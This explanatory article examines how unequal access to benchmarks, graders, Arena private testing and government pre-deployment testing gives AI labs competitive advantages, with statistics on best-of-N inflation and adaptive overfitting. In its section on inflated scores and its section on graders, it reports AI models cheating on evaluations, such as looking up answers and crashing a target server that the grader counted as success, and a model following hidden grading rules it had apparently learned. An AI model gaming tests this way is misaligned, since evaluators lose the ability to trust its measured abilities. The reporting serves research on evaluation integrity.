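# Unequal access to AI evaluation resources as a competitive advantage among AI labs

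## Evaluation resources and the parties that control them

AI labs, the companies that build large general-purpose models, rely on tests to learn what their models can do and to convince others of it. An evaluation resource is anything a lab needs to test a model or have someone else test it: questions, graders, software, expert testers, the testers' findings, or a place in a testing programme. Labs own some of these resources. Research groups, other companies and governments hold the rest and share them on varying terms. Unequal access can therefore give one lab a competitive advantage over another with an equally good model, through higher scores, better safety evidence or an earlier release.

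### What labs use tests for

During development, engineers use test results to decide which changes to a model to keep. Some of those results come from Arena, a website that shows users two anonymous answers to the same prompt and ranks models by their votes. It began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and later became a company, according to McKay's *Chatbot Arena Rebrands as LMArena, Becomes a Company*. The company, then called LMArena, told users that their votes had already changed how labs train models, which ones they release and what they improve next. It has an interest in making that claim, but labs do supply it with models, and the encyclopedia article *Arena (AI platform)* notes that the site has hosted previews of unreleased models.

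Customers and investors can seldom test a model thoroughly themselves, so they rely on published scores. Governments also buy models, and NIST, the US standards agency, says its AI testing unit has an agreement with the General Services Administration, the federal purchasing agency, to support evaluation during procurement.

Tests also affect whether a lab releases a model and with what protections. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes several companies that added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing before release could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks that year, which set out how they plan to manage the risks of more capable models. Most such commitments remain voluntary.

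### From a question to a published score

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which evaluators use to compare models. GPQA-Diamond, a widely used example, consists of 198 difficult science questions with four possible answers each. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* traces the route from such a question to a score. (Epoch AI is a research group that runs benchmarks independently of the labs.)

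An evaluator first wraps the question in a prompt template, which might instruct the model to reason step by step and finish with a single letter. The evaluator chooses sampling settings such as temperature, which governs the randomness of the output, and sends the prompt through an API, the interface by which outside programs reach the model. A script then picks the letter out of the reply and checks it against the answer key. Open-ended tasks need another kind of grader, often a second language model. The score is the share of correct answers:

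score = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n

where n is the number of questions and each s is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. NIST's *New Report* of February 2026, on statistical models for AI evaluation, gives the usual standard error of this average as the standard deviation of the results divided by √n. For 198 questions and a score near 77%, that comes to about three percentage points. When Epoch AI ran the open model gpt-oss with various prompts and temperatures, its average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, and the differences were not statistically significant.

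The setup matters far more for agents, models that use tools over many steps. An agent works inside a scaffold, the software that supplies its instructions and tools. Epoch AI reports that changing only the scaffold changed scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of 500 programming problems, by up to 11% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model. The API implementation can matter as much. MiniMax reported a gap of 23 percentage points on another agent benchmark between its own implementation and the standard one. A lab knows which settings suit its model, while an outside evaluator has to find them by experiment.

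This freedom could let developers report flattering scores, though the evidence on GPQA is fairly reassuring. Anthropic reported 65% on GPQA-Diamond for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whereas Epoch AI measured 55%, give or take three points, over 16 runs and attributed the gap to differences in settings. Such a gap seems unusual, since most developers' own GPQA scores for models released between 2023 and 2025 agreed closely with Epoch AI's independent runs. However, GPQA is simple to run, and the comparison did not cover agent benchmarks.

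### Private questions and outside testers

A held-out set is a set of test questions that its owner keeps from developers so that scores reflect ability rather than preparation. Contamination occurs when test questions or answers end up in a model's training data. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists several ways this happens: developers scrape the benchmark's files from the web, or blog posts and teaching materials that discuss the questions; they fine-tune on collections that contain similar items; or they deliberately include the test to raise a score.

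Public benchmark questions spread widely. *Infini-gram mini* (2025), which presents a search tool for internet-scale text, reports that 27.7% of the entries in MMLU, a long-standard test of academic knowledge, were contaminated when checked against one large training corpus. Restricting access to a benchmark helps but does not guarantee that models never train on its material. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) points out that the material can still reach a model indirectly, for instance through training on another model's outputs.

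Contamination matters for competition between labs when it favours some of them over others. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) tested a detection method on 74 models, most of them deliberately contaminated in known ways, and then applied it to 47 publicly released ones. Contamination raised scores across the board but rarely changed the models' order. A leak that reaches every lab therefore distorts absolute scores more than rankings, but this finding gives little reason to expect the same when only one lab has access.

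A leaderboard is a public ranking of models by test score or by users' votes. Some testing, such as red-teaming, does not produce a ranking. Red-teaming means trying to make a model fail or do harm to find its weaknesses. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) contrasts its changing, adversarial attacks with the fixed inputs of a benchmark. A lab can red-team its own models or bring in a third-party evaluator, an outside organisation that tests them. Testing done before the public can use a model is called pre-deployment testing.

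Two government bodies do much of this work. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the testing unit within NIST, and the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a British government research organisation that tests leading models before and after release. CAISI was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, and NIST now calls it the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The latest change follows the federal government's adoption of "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" (Terrill, 2026, *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon*). The unit's main agreements with labs predate that change and use the name CAISI.

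Independent evaluators also include METR and Apollo Research. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy think tank IAPS, argues that these two groups and CAISI lack the time and model access needed for rigorous testing. Labs compete for good testers, who in turn depend on the labs for limited access to models.

### Six kinds of access

Access to a test can mean six things, and a lab may have one of them without the rest.

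The most obvious advantage is access to the test questions. A lab that has them can train on them, or just study what they cover and prepare accordingly. Owners of held-out sets try to prevent this, but there are exceptions. OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a benchmark of advanced mathematics, and has exclusive access to part of it, as Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* discloses.

A lab can also learn from a test without seeing its questions, by running it repeatedly and keeping the changes that raise the score. It can also try many versions of a model and publish only the best result, as private testing on Arena has allowed. Evaluators can distort their own results in the same way. *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, advises them to adjust prompts and settings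 on one part of a benchmark, typically 70–80% of the items, and to report results only from a separate part they have not looked at. It also advises them to record the settings they discarded. However, the guide addresses third-party evaluators, and often only the lab knows how many versions it tried.

A lab that gets an early test slot has time to act on the result, and can announce a leading score while competitors are still waiting for theirs. Labs may have to queue even when a programme is open to all. In July 2026, NIST launched the AI Technology Evaluation, which scores models on data that developers cannot see (NIST, 2026). Anyone who accepts the rules may apply, but NIST tests models in order of arrival as capacity allows, and will accept only a very limited number in the opening phase.

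Detailed findings are more useful to an engineer than a score. An engineer cannot tell from a score of 60% what to fix, whereas a red-team report can contain the exact sequence of prompts that defeated a safeguard. The UK AI Security Institute has worked with Anthropic and OpenAI in this way, finding vulnerabilities and helping to strengthen protections, as described in its *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*. The collaboration is voluntary, and labs outside it have to find the same flaws by other means.

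A lab that owns an evaluation tool or a testing organisation gains control over how the tests work. OpenAI's public library simple-evals sends a one-line system message (standing instructions that precede the question) to some OpenAI models, a long one to two of Anthropic's Claude models, and none to reasoning models. There may be good reasons for each choice, and such details now make little difference on a test like GPQA-Diamond. Control over the defaults is more valuable on agent benchmarks, where the scaffold can move a score by more than a tenth. A lab that owns the testing organisation may also influence which models the organisation tests and what it publishes.

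Finally, a lab may know or shape the rules of evaluation. Most benchmark rules are public, but some government criteria are not, such as the classified threshold for hacking ability under US Executive Order 14409. Labs can also influence rules through ordinary cooperation. NIST accepted public comments on its draft guidance, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, until 31 March 2026, but the draft already drew on CAISI's experience of evaluating models with leading US AI organisations. Those organisations therefore had some influence on the text before the public saw it, even if none of them sought an advantage.

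The parties that control these resources differ a good deal, and so do the usual terms of access.

| Resource | Who controls it | Who usually gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Public benchmark questions | Academics, companies and others who publish them | Anyone |
| Held-out questions | Research groups such as Epoch AI; governments | The owner; sometimes a funder |
| Rankings by user vote | Arena, a company | Labs that supply models; the public sees the ranking |
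| Testing software | Labs, non-profits, companies and UK AISI | Anyone, where the code is open |
| Red-team findings | Labs, third-party evaluators and governments | The lab whose model they concern |
| Government pre-deployment tests | CAISI and UK AISI | Labs that cooperate with them |
| Rules and thresholds | Benchmark owners and governments | Anyone, unless private or classified |

Access to evaluation resources can be unequal even when a government owns them. UK AISI gives away Inspect, its software for running evaluations, but its experts can examine only a limited number of models. CAISI works through agreements with individual developers, and in May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI has done more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that had not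 yet been released.

### Real ability, apparent ability and time to release

Access to evaluation resources can give a lab an advantage in three ways. The lab may develop a better or safer model, get a higher score from a model that is no better, or release the same model sooner.

NIST's statistical work distinguishes real from apparent ability more exactly. Benchmark accuracy is a model's performance on the particular questions in a test, while generalized accuracy is its performance across the wider population of similar questions from which the test is a sample. Teaching a model more chemistry should raise both, but if the model memorises the answers to the test's chemistry questions, benchmark accuracy rises and generalized accuracy stays roughly the same. Even generalized accuracy covers only questions of the same type, so a model can be good at multiple-choice chemistry and of little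 use in a laboratory.

A model's score can be inflated without any misconduct by the lab. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman searched CAISI's past test records for cases in which a model had exploited a flaw in the test. Some models looked up answers online. On an internal benchmark that required models to exploit a specific software vulnerability, some instead crashed the target server by flooding it with traffic, and the automatic grader counted this as success. Such cheating accounted for at least 4.8% of the records on that benchmark, compared with 0.3% or less for each type of cheating on two public benchmarks. A lab that reads the detailed records can discount these successes, but one that receives only the total score may mistake them for skill.

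How soon a lab can release a model depends more on when it gets evaluation results than on how the model performs. Suppose testers cannot rule out that a new model would help someone build a biological weapon. A lab that learns this three months before launch can develop safeguards while other work continues. If it learns this in the final week, it must postpone the launch or accept the risk.

Labs with the same kind of access can gain different advantages, depending on what they do with it. According to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*, AI companies use the institute's findings to strengthen their models' safeguards, which would be a real improvement in ability. But a company with a list of successful attacks could also block just those prompts without fixing the underlying weakness. Its model would then do better if testers repeated the same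 attacks, but would be no safer against new ones.

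## How seeing or repeating a test raises a score

A lab that can repeat a test may publish its luckiest result, and simple statistics give a good estimate of how much this raises the score. A lab can gain more by learning from the test, either by reading the questions or just by seeing how changes to the model affect its score.

### The best of several scores

Best-of-N selection means testing N versions of a model and reporting only the highest score. Each score is the sum of two parts:

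observed score = true ability + error

The error in an Arena score comes from which users happen to vote and what they ask, while the error in a benchmark score comes from the choice of questions and the randomness in the model's answers. A single score is as likely to be too high as too low, but the highest score among several versions tends to be too high, because a version whose error raises its score is more likely to come first.

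Suppose that N versions have the same true ability θ, and that their errors are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Then

expected best score = θ + m(N) × σ

where m(N) is the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution. Computers can calculate m(N) numerically, and there is also a simple upper bound:

m(N) ≤ √(2 ln N)

The proof uses the exponential of t times each draw, where t is any positive number. The value for the largest draw cannot exceed the sum of the values for all N draws, which has an expected value of N × exp(t²/2). Taking logarithms and applying Jensen's inequality gives m(N) ≤ (ln N)/t + t/2. The right-hand side is smallest when t = √(2 ln N), where it equals √(2 ln N).

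| Versions tested (N) | Expected best, in standard deviations above the truth | Upper bound | Rating points if σ = 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.18 | 6 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 1.79 | 13 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.15 | 17 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 2.57 | 22 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.03 | 28 |

The row for 27 matches the number of private variants that Meta tested on Arena before releasing Llama 4, according to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025). The value of σ comes from an experiment in the same paper, several of whose authors work at the AI company Cohere. In March 2025, they submitted two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B to Arena. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, each with a margin of error of about 21 points, which implies a σ of about 11. A 17-point gap is ordinary noise at that σ, yet four other models ranked between the two copies.

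A gain of 22 points is large on a leaderboard where scores are close together. Hays, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* that Arena's top model won only 58% of votes against the model in 20th place, which corresponds to a difference of about 56 points on Arena's scale.

The gain shrinks as votes accumulate, because σ is inversely proportional to the square root of their number. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, resampled 4,676 Arena votes, with a median of 163 per model, and found that the best of 27 versions would gain 45 points. At 3,464 votes per model, the median at launch on the live leaderboard, the projected gain is 10 points. When a single language model replaces the human voters, more data reduces the gain only from 56 points to 41, because the judge's own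 biases do not average out. Using three judges and five wordings of the prompt reduces it to 7.

### Luck and real differences

Labs usually test versions that differ in ability, so some of the winner's lead is real. If the versions' true abilities have standard deviation τ, the best observed score exceeds the average ability by m(N) × √(τ² + σ²), and a fraction τ²/(τ² + σ²) of that lead is real. If τ and σ are both 11 points, the best of 27 versions scores about 31 points above the average, and half of that lead is real. If τ is 22 instead, the lead is about 49 points, about 10 of which are luck.

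Singh and colleagues also submitted two different variants of Aya-Vision-32B, both candidates for release. They scored 1059 and 1097, with nine other models between them. That gap is a little over twice its standard error, so Arena's users probably did prefer the higher-scoring variant. The paper also simulates the effect of testing more variants, but its results are inconsistent. The main text gives a gain of about 50 points from testing 20 variants, while a summary box gives about 100 points from testing 10. Under the normal model, these gains imply spreads of about 27 and 65 points, so they cannot describe the same set-up. The smaller spread is closer to that of the real submissions.

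Hays and colleagues point out that labs gain nothing from lucky scores in private testing if the platform bases the public ranking only on votes it collects after release. A lab that tested privately still keeps the real improvement from picking its best version, which gives it an advantage over a competitor that had to choose without Arena's users.

Entering copies of a model can help a lab even when every copy stays on the public leaderboard. If ten labs have equally good models, each has a 10% chance of coming first. A lab that enters ten copies while the others enter one raises its chance to 10/19, or 53%. Hays and colleagues simulated new votes on Arena, treating its ratings on 1 January 2026 as correct. A single extra copy moved some models up by seven places or more. Gains were largest on specialised leaderboards such as coding, where each pair of models had fewer than 30 votes on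 average. The gains mostly disappeared for the very best models.

One proposed remedy is to have each lab rank its own models. The platform then caps each model's score at the lowest score of any model its lab ranked above it. A copy that scores high by luck therefore helps only if the lab had already ranked it first. In simulations, this rule removed nearly all the benefit of submitting copies.

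### How scores reveal a hidden test

Keeping a test's questions secret does not fully protect it, because every score reveals some information about the answers. If developers use earlier scores to design later models, those models can become fitted to the test's particular questions, which statisticians call adaptive overfitting.

In an extreme case, a contestant repeatedly submits random answers to a test of 1,000 yes-or-no questions. Each submission scores about 50%, but some score slightly more. The contestant keeps those that beat 50% and, for each question, takes the majority answer among them. This combined entry should score about 57% after 100 submissions and about 71% after 1,000. On new questions it would still score 50%, because the contestant has learned nothing about the subject.

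This could not happen if the contestant had chosen all the submissions in advance. With k submissions and n questions, the largest error would grow only with √(log k / n). For 1,000 models and 10,000 questions, every score would be within about 2.3 percentage points of its true value with 95% probability. When each submission can depend on earlier scores, the worst-case error grows much faster, roughly with √k.

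Theorists have proposed two main ways to limit the leak. One is the reusable holdout, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues presented in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015). Analysts work freely on a training set but can query the held-out data only through an algorithm called Thresholdout. If a result is about the same on both sets, the algorithm returns the training-set value, which reveals almost nothing about the held-out data. If the values differ by more than a threshold, the analyst has overfitted, and the algorithm returns the held-out value with some added noise. It can make only a limited number of these corrections. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) notes that the number of bad hypotheses the method can handle grows only with the square of the size of the held-out set. Thresholdout would also be awkward to apply to today's leaderboards, since labs seldom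 show evaluators their training data.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes a simpler method for competitions. The organiser chooses a step size, say one percentage point, and scores each new submission on the hidden test. If the score beats the previous best by more than the step, the organiser publishes it, rounded to the nearest step. Otherwise the contestant sees only the previous best again. Scores lie between 0% and 100%, so with a one-point step the organiser can publish only about 100 new best scores, however many submissions there are. The random guesser in the example above would learn very little, since hardly any guesses would beat the previous best by a full step.

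Blum and Hardt proved that the Ladder's error is at most of order (log(kn)/n)^(1/3). Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions, at the time used a method whose error can grow with √k. Blum and Hardt also ran the Ladder on the real submissions to one Kaggle competition and got almost the same leaderboard as Kaggle's, so using the Ladder would have done little harm to honest contestants.

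The guarantee weakens if a contestant has several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the amount of test data needed then grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Detailed feedback can also increase the amount of test data needed. Many leaderboards now publish separate scores for coding, mathematics and other tasks, and which model is best can depend on how the tasks are weighted. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) proves that for a fixed number of criteria, the test size needed to keep the best scores accurate grows only with log k. Once the number of criteria reaches the order of log k, the required size grows with √k.

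They also attacked stored results from four language-model benchmarks. Each submission was a "router" that sent each question to one of two existing models according to a random rule. They kept the rules that did better according to the feedback and combined them by majority vote. When the leaderboard revealed only new overall records, the final router came first on the reused questions but not on fresh ones in 48.5% of trials. When it revealed task-by-task scores for routers that no earlier submission had matched or beaten on every task, this happened in 95.2% of trials. The attacks used 2,048 submissions on one benchmark and 32,768 on each of the others, far more than most hosted leaderboards would accept. However, a lab with its own copy of the test can run it as often as it likes, whatever the leaderboard's rules on publishing results.

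### Three ways to use visible questions

A lab that can see a test's questions can train on them, collect training data that resembles them, or use them to choose among checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training). No experiment compares all three directly, but the evidence suggests that training on the questions raises scores the most and choosing among checkpoints the least.

Training on the questions has the largest effect because a model can memorise the answers. *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025) describes training small variants of T5, an older Google model, on the public test sets of HELM, a suite of language tasks. The models then reached strong leaderboard scores without any meaningful ability to generalise. A lab may not need to train on the whole suite. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) treats each dataset in a suite as a voter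 and each model as a candidate, then examines how many voters a lab must "bribe", by training on their questions, to win. In the worst case no efficient algorithm can find the smallest set, but this offers limited protection because a lab can use any set that lets it win.

Training on data that resembles a benchmark's questions can also raise scores a great deal, and part of the gain may reflect real improvement in ability. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a way to select such data. Engineers measure how closely each document in a sample of 10 million web documents resembles the benchmark's questions. They then train a classifier to predict that resemblance and use it to filter the full pool of billions of documents. Even the top-ranked documents were only moderately similar to the questions, so a search for copied test items would find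 little.

Singh and colleagues measured the effect by fine-tuning models on a fixed amount of data and raising the share that came from Arena from zero to 70%. The models' win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed test made of Arena-style prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks.

Choosing the best of N checkpoints has a smaller effect, because the part due to luck is limited. On GPQA-Diamond, where the standard error is about three percentage points, the best of 27 equally good checkpoints would score at most about six points too high on average. The real figure should be lower, because the checkpoints all answer the same questions and so share some of their error.

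A promise not to train on a test rules out only the first of these uses. OpenAI made such a promise about FrontierMath, and *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) describes the promise as purely verbal. A lab could keep such a promise and still use the questions to pick a checkpoint or decide which kinds of mathematics to buy more data for. An outsider would struggle to detect either practice, because the questions never enter the training data.

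### Graders as training environments

Many newer tests grade a model's work without a conventional answer key. A programming test, for example, may consist of a task, a computer environment and hidden checks that the finished program must pass. Reinforcement learning uses the same components. A model attempts a task many times, receives a reward for success and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned the reward. A lab that has the tasks and the grader can therefore train a model directly on the test without seeing a correct answer. The model may learn the skill being tested, but it may also learn what that particular grader rewards.

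*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) discusses a model that appears to have seen a test beforehand. Schaeffer and Räuker had found that the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 stated hidden grading rules from the agent benchmark Terminal-Bench in 23.3% of its attempts, although its instructions did not contain them. Its predecessor never did. When the two auditors changed a task to contradict a hidden rule, Kimi K3.1 still followed the rule.

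A replication with the Pro version of the model found possible hidden rules in 14.3% of tasks during normal work, compared with 1.6% for its predecessor. One task asked for a four-part harmony in the style of Bach without specifying vocal ranges. When the researchers prompted the model to list its instructions, it gave all four ranges that the hidden checks used. An automatic judge produced the overall counts, so they are approximate. They also don't show how the model learned the rules. The checks may have been in its training data, or it may have inferred them from rewards.

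### Measurements of overfitting

Earlier evidence on reused tests was reassuring. In 2019, Roelofs and colleagues reviewed more than 100 Kaggle competitions and found little sign of severe overfitting. The same year, Recht and colleagues collected new test images for well-known vision benchmarks. Absolute accuracy changed, but newer models largely kept their gains over older ones. Allouah and Duchi recount one explanation, that researchers respond mainly to clear improvements over the previous best and so behave as if they were using the Ladder.

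That experience may not carry over to language models. Older benchmarks usually came with a fixed training set, so contestants had few other ways to prepare for the test. *Leaderboard Incentives* (Chen, Zhang and Hardt, 2026) points out that language-model developers choose their own training data. The test questions are also often public.

Recent measurements vary widely between models. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* examined four base models (models that have not yet had the final stages of training) on 20 benchmarks. The researchers let each model keep writing after it answered a question and checked whether it reproduced other questions from the same test, with their answers. They recalculated the scores with every reproduced item marked wrong.

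| Base model | Original average | Average with leaked items marked wrong |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 77.95 | 76.48 |
| Hy3-preview | 79.86 | 78.55 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 80.01 | 75.03 |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 85.17 | 68.55 |

ERNIE, from the Chinese company Baidu, fell from first place to last. It had reproduced 96% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming test, including a spelling mistake in one of them. The adjustment is harsh because a model might have solved some leaked items anyway, but the matching rule was strict and would miss paraphrased leaks. The earlier finding that contamination rarely reorders leaderboards may not hold when models differ greatly in how much of the tests they have absorbed, as these did.

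Another approach is to change familiar questions and see whether scores fall. The same researchers ran two agents on 89 programming tasks and on modified versions from the MaxxBench benchmark. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5%, and Kimi K3.1 Pro from 83.8% to 68.0%. In an audit of six older models, *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* found that accuracy on MMLU questions fell by an average of 7.0 percentage points when indirect references replaced the original wording, and by 19.8 points in law and ethics. Some of these drops could have occurred because the altered questions were harder. Comparing the drops between models is therefore more informative than looking at the size of each drop, and the two agents' drops differed by only 2.5 points.

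There is also evidence against widespread gaming. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared models' estimated ability on benchmarks that leading labs publicise with their estimated ability on benchmarks that no leading lab reports. Tuning models to the publicised tests, or reporting only flattering results, should make the first estimate higher, but the difference was not statistically significant. However, the comparison would miss a lab that prepared equally for both groups, and an average across many labs could hide an effect at one with unusual access.

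### Leaderboards as games

Game theorists have begun to study the incentives that leaderboards create for labs. In a model by Chen and colleagues, each lab has a fixed true ability and can pay for extra training that raises its test score but not its ability. Its payoff is the reward for its rank minus the cost of that training. They proved that current benchmarks generally have no Nash equilibrium, a state in which no lab would gain by changing only its own choice.

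When two labs are closely matched, the weaker one can overtake the stronger with a little test-specific training, so the stronger one has to respond. Once the stronger lab is far enough ahead, the weaker one stops this training, and the leader needs less of it too. When the leader cuts back, the weaker lab has a reason to try again.

Under tune-before-test, their proposed solution, the organiser trains every model on the same small set of relevant examples before scoring it. Labs then gain little from having already prepared for the test. In a case study, after 3,000 steps of such training, a developer would have needed at least 384,668 further steps to change the ranking. Under mild conditions, the only equilibrium has labs doing no test-specific training and the ranking following true ability. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) offers a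 variant that needs no separate set of training examples. It first trains each model on one example from the benchmark, then uses the remaining questions for both reinforcement learning and the final evaluation. This brought models' rankings on two mathematics tests much closer together. Both methods require the organiser to fine-tune the models, so labs that keep their models private would have to allow this.

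A few points gained through luck or preparation can now move a model past more competitors than before, because the leading models' scores are getting closer. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) used data from Arena and OpenRouter, a service that gives users access to many models, and found that developers improve most in the categories where they lag. As a result, the top of the rankings has become more crowded, even though labs keep some distinct strengths.

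Chen and colleagues' basic model assumes that test-specific training costs every lab the same. Unequal access breaks that assumption, because a lab that can see the questions or run the grader gains more points for the same money. Chen and colleagues also proved that lowering one lab's costs proportionally is equivalent to increasing its reward for each rank. A lab with lower costs therefore has more reason than its competitors to spend on points that do not reflect ability.

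## Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Arena lets labs test unreleased models on its users and see the results privately. Some labs have done this far more than others. Both Arena and its critics have published figures on the practice, making it the best-documented case of unequal access to a shared test.

### From blind votes to ratings

Arena chooses two models and shows the user an answer from each. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) lists four possible votes: A is better, B is better, tie, or both are bad. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, so reputation cannot sway it. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only these blind votes count towards the rankings.

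Arena converts the votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method for paired comparisons. Each model i has a positive strength πᵢ, and

P(i beats j) = πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ)

Software estimates the model strengths that best fit the votes and puts them on a scale where 400 points represent a tenfold difference in strength. A 17-point lead, the gap between Cohere's two identical entries, means winning about 52% of votes, and a 100-point lead means winning about 64%. The method gives more credit for beating strong opponents. It can also compare two models that were never matched directly, as long as a chain of other matches links them.

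Unreleased models go through a separate process, which LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* already described in 2024. Arena adds the model under an anonymous label and collects votes until its rating is stable. It then privately gives the lab the result and removes the model. For example, users voted on OpenAI's GPT-5 under the codename "summit", according to *Arena (AI platform)*. Arena publishes scores only for models the public can use. A lab can therefore enter several versions, release the one voters like best and leave the other scores unpublished.

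### The Llama 4 launch

Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025. One of them, Llama 4 Maverick, ranked above OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash on Arena, and Singh and colleagues report that it placed second. But the version on the leaderboard was different from the one Meta had made available for download.

The programmer Willison (2025) reproduced Arena's response on his blog. Arena said that Meta's interpretation of the policy did not match what Arena expected of labs, and that Meta should have made clear that its entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena released more than 2,000 battle results for public review, added the downloadable version to the site and changed its rules.

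Arena itself said that the two versions differed. The episode is weaker evidence that Meta benefited from picking a version that scored well by luck, because Meta had tuned the model to please voters, which could have raised its rating regardless of how many versions Meta tried.

### Counting the private models

Singh and colleagues combined several sets of records covering January 2024 to April 2025. The records included about 2 million battles (Arena's term for its head-to-head comparisons) and 243 models from 42 providers. Arena removes private battles from the data it releases, so the researchers also collected 5,800 battles from the live site between January and March 2025. They asked the anonymous models who had made them and attributed a model to a company if its answers consistently named that company.

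The researchers found 27 private models from Meta, all in March, and another 16 on Arena's vision leaderboard, for a total of 43. Google had 10, and Amazon was also among the most active. The startup Reka had one, and academic labs had none. Cohere had four, all part of the researchers' own experiment.

These counts are approximate because a model can misidentify its developer. They also come from a period just before a major Meta launch, so they are weak evidence of how Meta compares with other labs over a full year. Arena did not dispute the figure of 27 in its reply.

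The researchers also cite rapid changes at the top of the leaderboard as evidence. A Google model took first place on 14 November 2024, an OpenAI model replaced it on 20 November, and a new Google version regained the lead a day later. They argue that one lab could hardly top the ranking twice in a week without testing several versions at once. That is plausible, but a lab could also have several models ready without using Arena to choose between them.

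### Who received the votes and prompts

Labs get data as well as scores from private testing. When a model runs on its developer's own API, the developer can collect every prompt that Arena sends to it. Developers whose models ran on another company's servers had to rely on publicly released data or request 20% of the data involving their models.

Singh and colleagues estimated each group's share of the data from the number of battles that included its models. Their table of licences separates open-weight models, which anyone can download, from fully open-source models, which have fewer restrictions.

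| Type of model | Estimated share of Arena data | Share of models retired or inactive |
|---|---|---|
| Proprietary | 61.4% | 80% |
| Open-weight | 29.7% | 87.8% |
| Fully open-source | 8.9% | 89% |

OpenAI received an estimated 20.4% of all Chatbot Arena data and Google 19.2%. Together with Meta and Anthropic, they received 62.8%, or 68 times the combined share of leading academic and non-profit labs such as Stanford and Allen AI. These estimates measure how many prompts each lab received, and nobody outside the labs knows how many they used for training. Two labs can receive the same prompt because every battle involves two models.

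A lab can collect a larger share of prompts by entering more versions. Going from one version to three raised Cohere's share from 5.9% to 19.4%. The share also depends on how often Arena chooses to show each model. On their busiest days, individual models from Google and OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of battles, compared with 22.0% for xAI, 17.9% for Meta and 3.3% for Reka. These are single-day peaks, so they probably exaggerate the usual differences.

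Arena also retires models. "The Leaderboard Illusion" found that 205 of the 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in battles, although Arena officially listed only 47 as retired. This had happened to 80% of proprietary models and a slightly higher share of open ones.

Retiring models can distort ratings when users' questions change. The share of prompts in Russian rose from 1% in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024, and a model retired early would get no credit for answering well in Russian. The researchers simulated 2,000 battles among four models while the mix of tasks changed. Retiring one model halfway through changed the final order of all four. In another simulation, with seven models, they restricted which models could be paired, and the ratings put four of the models in the wrong order.

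Both simulations show that such errors are possible, but not that they are common on Arena. The first simulation relied on very large differences in skill, with one model beating another 90% of the time on the first task and 20% on the second. Real models near the top of Arena are much more closely matched.

### Training on Arena data

In the experiment where Arena data more than doubled a model's win rate on ArenaHard, the researchers fine-tuned three copies of a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model. Each copy trained for 1,300 steps of 128 examples, with Arena data making up 0%, 30% or 70% of the mix. OpenAI's GPT-4o then compared the copies' answers to 500 difficult ArenaHard prompts with those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

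Most of the improvement came from the first portion of Arena data. The win rate was 42.7% with 30% Arena data (about 50,000 training examples) and 49.9% with 70%. Scores on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, did not improve. They were 66.5% with no Arena data, 64.4% with 30% and 65.9% with 70%.

Old prompts are useful partly because users repeat themselves. Among 197,217 single-turn conversations that Cohere received through its API, an average of 20% each month were duplicates or near-duplicates. In January 2025, 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word. LMArena has said that around 70% of prompts each month are new, so no model can be prepared for what it will face. But labs can still prepare to some extent for the other 30%, and they can learn what kinds of questions users tend to ask.

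### Arena's reply

Arena published a reply that disputed six claims and clarified a point about sampling. Some of the disagreements arise only because the two sides define terms differently.

Arena's first objection was to a figure of 8.8% for the share of open models, which it put at 40.9%. The lower figure covers only fully open-source models. Adding the paper's share for open-weight models brings the total to 38.6%, close to Arena's figure, so the two sides mostly disagree about which models to call open.

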